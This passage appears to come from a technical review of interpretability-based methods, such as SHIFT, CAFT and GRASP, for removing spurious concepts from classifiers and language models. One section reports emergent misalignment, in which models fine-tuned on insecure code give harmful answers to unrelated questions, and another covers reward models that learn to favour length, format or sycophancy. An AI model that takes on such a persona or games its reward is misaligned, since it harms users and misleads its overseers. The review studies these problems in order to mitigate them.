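*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to adding new data and measured its speed. Correcting concept labels in a model for knee X-rays took 2.36 minutes, compared with 297.77 minutes for retraining. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.881 for the edited model and 0.883 for the retrained one. In a bird classifier, the gap between the edited and retrained models grew slightly as more concepts were deleted.

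These edits are useful for correcting wrong labels but poorly suited to removing spurious concepts. They approximate a model retrained on the same images without the deleted concept, much like the ordinary retraining that replaced "lake" with "water". A perfect approximation would reproduce that replacement. Lin and colleagues deleted concepts at random and did not measure worst-group accuracy, so their results don't show whether the method reduces reliance on a shortcut.

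### Carrying a correction back into an ordinary network

A hospital may want to keep its existing network and use a concept bottleneck model only to repair it. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents a method for this called CBM-HNMU. It trains a concept bottleneck model to imitate the network's outputs on classes that the network often confuses. A language model supplies the concepts. CRAFT uses the network to extract image crops, and CLIP measures how well each crop matches each concept.

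The method then searches a validation set for concepts that lower the score of the correct class or raise the score of a wrong one, and sets their weights to zero. Finally, the original network learns to reproduce the edited model's predictions for the confused classes while keeping its own predictions for the others. If the original network gives the other classes a combined probability of 30%, the edited model determines how to divide the remaining 70% among the confused classes.

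In one example, a network misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea, partly because of a concept that the language model had described as a "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". After the correction, the concept's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the network classified the sword lily correctly. Accuracy rose in every reported combination of network and dataset, typically by about 1 percentage point and at most by 2.64.

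Choosing the right concepts accounts for only part of this gain. Xiong and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen concepts for two networks on three datasets. The average gain was 0.72 points with their selection and 0.30 points with random concepts. The additional training on the validation set may explain the gain with random concepts.

Automatic selection also makes the method unsuitable for finding most shortcuts. The method removes concepts that cause errors on the validation set. If rulers usually lie beside malignant lesions in that set, using them would prevent more errors than it causes, so the method would probably keep the "ruler" concept. A dermatologist could choose the concepts instead, but transferring the edit to the original network might still fail. On images where rulers and irregular borders usually occur together, the network can reproduce the edited model's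 predictions while still using the ruler. To check for this, researchers would have to delete "ruler" from the concept model, complete the transfer, and test the original network on malignant lesions without a ruler and benign lesions with one.

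## Removing unwanted concepts from language models

A hospital's archive usually has at least a few images of malignant lesions without a ruler, but in some text datasets the spurious concept always matches the label. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an example in *Sparse Feature Circuits* from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could classify all the training data correctly by learning either profession or gender.

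Many of the methods in the previous two sections fail on such data. The labels for gender and profession are identical, so erasing everything that covaries with gender also erases the profession. CBDebug's reweighting doesn't help either, because there are no male nurses to upweight. Someone has to decide which of the two concepts the classifier should use.

### Judging features one at a time

Marks and colleagues leave this decision to a person. Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders to break a language model's activations down into features, and keeps whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct as a separate error term. It then looks for the features that affect the classifier most. A feature's effect is the change in some measure m of the output when the feature's activation a drops to zero:

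effect = m(x with a = 0) − m(x)

Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients. A single gradient can give a poor estimate, as in the earlier example where the output is the smaller of a and 1, and a is 3. They therefore average the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual value. In the example this average is about a third, so multiplying it by the change of −3 gives roughly the right effect, −1.

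For the biographies, they used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found 67 features that mattered. They read the texts that most activated each feature and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biographies.

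The test set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The "gender" column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, which should be close to 50% if the classifier ignores gender. All figures are percentages from 2024.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
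| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without 55 neurons, chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Without 55 features, chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Judging from the first row, the original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with further training came within three points of the oracle in the worst group, although the oracle had trained on examples from those last two groups. Further training didn't bring the shortcut back, whereas the bird classifier replaced "lake" with "water". The 55 features probably carried most of the information about gender, so the classifier had little left to relearn.

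Removing neurons worked much less well, even when gender labels were used to choose which ones to remove. Marks and colleagues tried to judge neurons by hand but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They don't report what happens after removing 55 of the 67 features at random. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from the human judgements and how much from cutting the classifier down to 12 features.

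In the worst group, SHIFT appears to beat the features chosen with gender labels, but the 62.9% figure is inconsistent with the rest of its row. With four groups of equal size, the other two columns imply an average accuracy of about 84% for male nurses and female professors. If one of these groups were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. It is safer to conclude that choosing features by human judgement worked about as well overall as choosing them with gender labels.

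SHIFT needs neither gender labels nor examples of the unusual combinations, and nobody has to suspect gender in advance. The researchers did know about the gender shortcut, though, because they had built the dataset around it, and someone who expects it will more easily recognise features for "she" and "her" as irrelevant. SHIFT also can't remove a shortcut that lies in the error term, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

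*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and reports a profession accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 88.5% for ordinary autoencoders. But it selects features using the balanced labels instead of a human judge, and its figures for ordinary autoencoders are identical to the ones Marks and colleagues got with human judgement. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of the new autoencoders with that of the labels.

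### Keeping a concept out during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes earlier than SHIFT, which repairs a classifier after training. Someone first identifies directions for the unwanted concept in the model's activations. CAFT then projects these directions out throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. The directions come from either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.

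A common test fine-tunes a coding model on programs with hidden security flaws. The model is meant to learn only to write such code, but it also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a malicious persona that all the training examples share. They point out that emergent misalignment did not appear in an earlier experiment that presented the same insecure code as educational material.

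They argue that CAFT removes too much, because the model may need the concept for legitimate purposes. Their own method, GRASP, tries to prevent only new reliance on it. They first fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small update ΔW to each weight matrix. The strongest component of this update has the form uvᵀ, meaning that it detects the direction v in a layer's input and writes the direction u to its output. They then discard the update and fine-tune again, subtracting this component from every gradient g:

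g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. If u and v are both (1, 0), a gradient with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 4). The original weights keep whatever they already have along this component.

The table compares the methods on a model with 32 billion parameters. The CAFT figures come from the earlier paper. The first column excludes incoherent answers, and the last column shows the share of code completions with a vulnerability, which was 39.9% before fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

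| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
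| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with principal components removed most of the misalignment, but also about a sixth of the improvement that fine-tuning had produced on the intended task. With autoencoder features, it removed less of that improvement but left more than half of the misalignment. In the rows for the labelled direction, misalignment came back in the second epoch, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute to the model finding new directions for the persona. Misalignment did not come back with GRASP, at least in 800 answers to eight questions.

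GRASP's lead was less clear on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on subtly wrong medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 2.7% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. GRASP reduced this to 0.5%. Applying CAFT's kind of ablation to GRASP's direction reduced it only to 1.3%, but the resulting model followed the intended style of medical advice more closely, scoring 2.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.28 for GRASP.

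The third test used financial posts from Reddit, 70% of which leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning on these posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With ablation during fine-tuning, it rose almost as much, to 0.459, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The model trained with GRASP also gave better financial advice than the one with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 out of 5 against 0.77. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP only limited the damage from poor training data.

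Nobody has to name the concept that GRASP removes, so the method depends on the strongest component being the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it is under certain assumptions. The task must spread over many components, and the spurious concept must come as a surprise to the pretrained model, so that it produces larger gradients than the task. With enough data, the alignment between the component they find and the persona is at least

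1 − 2t / (s√r)

where t is the size of the task's average gradient, s is the size of the persona's and r is the number of components over which the task spreads. If t is a fifth of s and r is 16, the alignment is at least 0.9.

Many familiar shortcuts don't meet the assumption about surprise. A pretrained model was probably trained on many texts in which nurses are women, so the link between gender and profession in the biographies would hardly be surprising, and GRASP might remove part of the task instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component before removing it, which again requires someone to interpret it.

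### Simple probes and prompts do as well or better

Sparse autoencoders have no clear advantage even in detecting concepts, which should be easier than removing them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared language model probes that used up to 128 autoencoder features with probes that used the activations directly, on 113 yes-or-no tasks.

The researchers tested whether feature probes help someone who already has ordinary probes. For each task, they chose the best probe on validation data and measured its accuracy on new data, once with and once without feature probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, a feature probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including feature probes slightly lowered the average accuracy. They didn't help with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression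 did better than feature probes when some training labels were wrong, and usually also when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried a method similar to SHIFT, with language models replacing the human judge. For three tasks on which the feature probes had transferred badly, one model labeled the eight most useful features and another ranked the labels by relevance. In a task about the phrase "living room", "mentions of living rooms" ranked first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 in this task and 0.052 in another. Kantamneni and colleagues contradict themselves about the third task, reporting an increase of 0.077 after pruning but concluding that the task needs all eight features. The gains in the first two tasks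 are small compared with SHIFT's, so irrelevant features explain at most part of the poor transfer.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tests steering, which means changing activations so that a concept appears in the model's answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection. The difference between average activations was among the best methods for detection.

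Wrong labels may explain part of this result. *AxBench* takes its concepts from existing lists of labels for autoencoder features, so a mislabeled feature fails even if it reliably controls something else. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead took its labels from the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA fine-tuning on several topics, but prompting was still better.

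The new labels are only part of the reason for this result. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Even with the old labels, their selected features outperformed random ones. An auditor who needs to control a particular concept can't choose it to suit the available features, so *AxBench* is closer to her situation.

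Prompting has an advantage in these tests because developers train language models to follow instructions. Removing knowledge is a different task, but the evidence for autoencoders is no better there. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which changing autoencoder features was less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget information about biological weapons.

### Discovering a concept and acting on it

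Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong use. Each comparison starts from a concept that somebody has already named, and there are good alternatives to autoencoders for that. A probe on the original activations also has more information, since the autoencoder's reconstruction always loses some. The alternatives are much less useful for listing concepts that nobody has thought of. In one example, researchers used autoencoders to find which properties of news headlines predict readers' engagement, and obtained more statistically significant hypotheses than with topic models or by prompting a language model.

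Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for removal. Once researchers have used a feature to find a possible concept, they can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether the relation holds. A feature that misses half of the relevant texts can therefore still be useful for discovery, whereas using it for removal would leave half of the problem in place.

SHIFT fits this argument only in part, since it uses the same features to discover gender and to remove it. Someone who has noticed gender could instead collect texts about men and women in many professions, learn a direction for gender from them and erase it with LEACE. Comparing this with SHIFT on the biographies would show whether the features are still useful once gender has been discovered. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders could become useful for known concepts, and they cite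 some positive results.

### Length and style in reward models

Spurious concepts also matter in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. People may prefer an answer because it is correct, but a reward model can learn to favour long or neatly formatted answers, and the language model then learns to produce them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the reward model's error as a direct path from non-causal factors to the reward, and requires that changing such a factor leave the reward unchanged.

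*SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of answers that differ in format or style to find the responsible features, then suppresses those features when the reward model is in use, without retraining. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts from the difference in activations between a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer may be both longer and more confident, and a sparse decomposition alone doesn't determine which feature represents which property. *BiasReducer* therefore trains chosen features to represent properties from a list, including length, confidence and sycophancy. This makes the feature names more trustworthy, but the method can't find properties that aren't on the list.

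Using rewards to find features can introduce a confound. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward answers, labelled "good reasoning", with 1,000 low-reward answers, labelled "bad reasoning". The high-reward answers are also longer. A feature that separates the two groups could therefore respond to sound reasoning, length, or the presence of a conclusion.

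### Would a wrong label be noticed?

Language models usually write the labels for autoencoder features, and they can also help score those labels. Peng and colleagues describe how a language model marks which texts in a set contain the concept named in the label, and researchers measure how well these marks agree with the feature's values.

This score can be high for a wrong label if the test texts contain no near misses. Suppose a feature responds to women in medical settings but is labelled "nursing". In a general collection of texts, most passages that activate the feature may well be about nurses, and hardly any of the others will be, so the label matches the feature's activations almost everywhere. The mistake would show up only in near misses, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons.

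*AxBench* includes a stricter test of concept detectors. For each concept, a language model finds related words with several meanings and writes texts that use them in a different sense. For example, a detector for river banks should not respond to a text about a savings bank. These texts show whether a detector responds to a word regardless of its meaning, but not whether it confuses two concepts that occur together, such as nursing and gender.

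Jørgensen and Hansen's tags provide near misses of another kind, because all the posts in one comparison come from the same forum. A feature for sport in general can't pass as "baseball" when the other posts are about football and tennis. Their score, a version of the F1 score, also punishes false alarms heavily:

score = 2·TPR / (2·TPR + 999·FPR + FNR)

TPR is the share of posts with the tag in which the feature is active, FNR is the share of those posts in which it is inactive, and FPR is the share of posts without the tag in which it is active. A feature that is active in half of the baseball posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.40. If it is active in 1% of the others instead, the score falls to 0.09.

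They then steer with each feature and check whether the labelled topic appears in the model's answers. This guards against labels that fit only one dataset, a problem earlier research had found with single neurons. However, steering tests what a feature produces, not what activates it. A feature could make a model write about baseball and also be active in texts about cricket, so an auditor who switched it off would affect both.

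For spurious concepts, the most informative texts for checking a feature's label separate the labeled concept from its likely confounders. The pairs of answers in *SteerRM* do this for format and style. Marks and colleagues also had suitable texts for gender, but they used their balanced biographies to evaluate the classifier, not to check the labels of its features. A feature correctly labeled "nursing" should be about as active for male nurses as for female ones, and inactive for professors of either gender.
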